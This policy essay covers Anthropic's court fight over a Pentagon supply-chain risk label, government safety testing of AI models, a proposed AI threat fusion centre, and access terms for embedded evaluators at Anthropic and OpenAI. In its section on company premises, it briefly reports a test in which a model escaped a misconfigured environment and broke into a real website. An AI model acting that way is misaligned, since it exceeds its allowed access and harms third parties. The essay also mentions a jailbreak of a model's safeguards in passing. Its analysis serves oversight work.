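Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began while the government was its customer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

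In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

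The government had mostly used supply-chain powers against suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic is an American company, and it challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The courts reached different results:

- In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.
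- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented.

A government can have a real security concern about a company and also want to punish it, so the two findings may be compatible. The California decision in Anthropic's favor doesn't bind the D.C. Circuit and did not free the company from the second designation.

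On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted that he could act immediately on urgent national security grounds. The trade association CCIA shares some of Anthropic's concern, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

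The full court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since the court turns down most requests for rehearing.

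### One government, several roles

The appeals ruling makes the government's position as both customer and safety tester more awkward. According to the law firm's analysis, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military customer has reason to worry about this, since it doesn't want a supplier to change a system during an operation. But a safety tester wants the developer to be able to change a model quickly. When Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, officials wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model within hours.

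The government could also use test results as evidence against a company. If testers found that a model refuses certain military tasks, or recorded how quickly the developer can change the model's behaviour, the Pentagon might use that to argue that the company is an unreliable supplier. No public evidence shows that officials have used safety tests of Claude this way. But the NSA is part of the department that made the designation, and the Trade Secrets Act would probably not stop the two from sharing information.

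In August, weeks before the deadline for removing Anthropic's products, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. The Pentagon may have had good reasons to allow this during the phase-out, but Anthropic was still dealing with one department that tested its models, used them and opposed it in court.

Software flaws create a further conflict, because the NSA can either report a flaw for repair or keep it for spying. A 2017 White House charter sets out how agencies weigh that choice, and it recognises that nondisclosure agreements with private partners can limit what the government may disclose. A badly written agreement for testing a model could therefore delay the repair of flaws that the model finds, even though early access is meant to get them repaired.

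### Separating testers from users

Aviation offers a precedent for separating the two roles. In the 1970s pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA, which had no such power, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

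CAISI is the obvious candidate for NASA's role, but it belongs to the Commerce Department. The department imposed the June export controls and pointed to CAISI when Congress asked for its analysis. A company could reasonably conclude that whatever it tells CAISI's testers will reach the people who can restrict its products.

Testers who discover an imminent danger have to be able to warn someone with the power to act, so completely separating them from the rest of the government would be a mistake. The government could write rules in advance for which findings testers may pass on, to whom and for what purpose. The rules might let testers report a working attack on the power grid immediately but bar the Pentagon from using ordinary test results in contract disputes. The NSA would need similar internal rules, because the people who can best judge a model's hacking ability are often those who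 would like to use it.

### Company premises and cleared staff

Testing inside the company keeps the weights where they are, lets reviewers see records they could not take away, and avoids relying on an outside tester's security. OpenAI describes an exercise in which a misconfigured test environment gave its models access to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. But companies also make such mistakes, as OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

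On-site testing works less well with classified material, so NNSA tested Claude in a classified cloud instead. It makes sense to move whichever secret, the model or the test material, is easier to protect in its new location. Testers should therefore go to the company for most biological tests, while the model will usually have to go to the government for nuclear weapons tests.

Giving some of the company's staff security clearances would let officials explain what they found. But clearances take a long time to get, and in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens. A cleared engineer might also know that a model needs changing but not be allowed to tell the rest of the team why.

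Hersman suggests adding one-time briefings for selected people and "tear-line" reports, which give the usable part of a secret finding at a lower classification. The list of warning signs that NNSA gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier served a similar purpose. Tear-line reports work best when the company can act without knowing the source. If the company doubts the finding, they work badly because it can't examine the evidence.

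### An AI threat fusion centre

Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where government and company experts could exchange classified information. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and new abilities in their models. Officials would contribute intelligence about people seeking weapons. The centre would also run classified tests, starting with biology.

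This would address a weakness in the current system: Anthropic can see what a suspicious scientist asks Claude but may not know whether that person has a laboratory. It might also reduce companies' legal risk. Hersman points out that a company could break export-control law by passing on a weapons-related finding, so keeping quiet may be safer. Firms that pool information also risk breaking antitrust law. A centre with a clear legal mandate could settle who may receive which information.

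To protect companies, the proposal would bar the use of shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and keep the centre separate from foreign intelligence collection. Companies would not have to hand over proprietary information or identifiable user logs, and they would help govern the centre.

Three of these protections need limits. Classified testing of an unreleased model already involves proprietary information, so the centre would need confidentiality terms as strict as those for any other tester. Companies should not help govern tests of their own models. The bar on punishment needs an exception for a developer that reports a serious danger and then refuses to act on it.

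Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels, such as CAISI's links with developers and the Frontier Model Forum's system for sharing threat information, would be faster than building new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in this recommendation, but the point about speed is fair. The June memorandum NSPM-11 gave agencies until 3 October to develop security partnerships with AI companies, and Hersman hoped these would include the centre. No announcement of a centre appears to have followed. A small biological programme inside an existing secure facility would be quicker to start than a full centre and would show whether companies share more.

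### The terms for embedded evaluators

Private evaluators' autumn 2026 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI deal with many of the same problems, and their terms are much easier to examine than the government's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later.

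| Evaluator | Time inside | What the company can keep out of public reports | What the evaluator can disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks for its first assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |
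| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment except free use of its models, and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

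Readers have to trust METR about the missing evidence, but its access to that evidence has already been useful. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

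OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access includes raw reasoning and at least one internal-only model but is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and any request for more access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Other safety researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

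The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, since outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't mention giving them to the government. OpenAI could allow Transluce to send the same unredacted report to CAISI in confidence, which would let officials see the evidence while protecting OpenAI's secrets from rivals.

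OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard practice for software flaws and makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy. A long delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety claims are wrong and publication would not help an attacker.

Private evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. After a pilot earlier in 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. METR had avoided inviting prominent comparisons between companies. A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote acknowledging that any company could have left the process without the public finding out.

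Officials with legal powers would depend less on goodwill, but they could adopt the best of these terms. CAISI could publish a short conclusion about an American model, state that it had left out company secrets or classified evidence, and explain whether the conclusion depended on what it left out. If a company disputed the classified part, an inspector general with the right clearance could check whether the evidence supported the finding and publish a yes-or-no answer.
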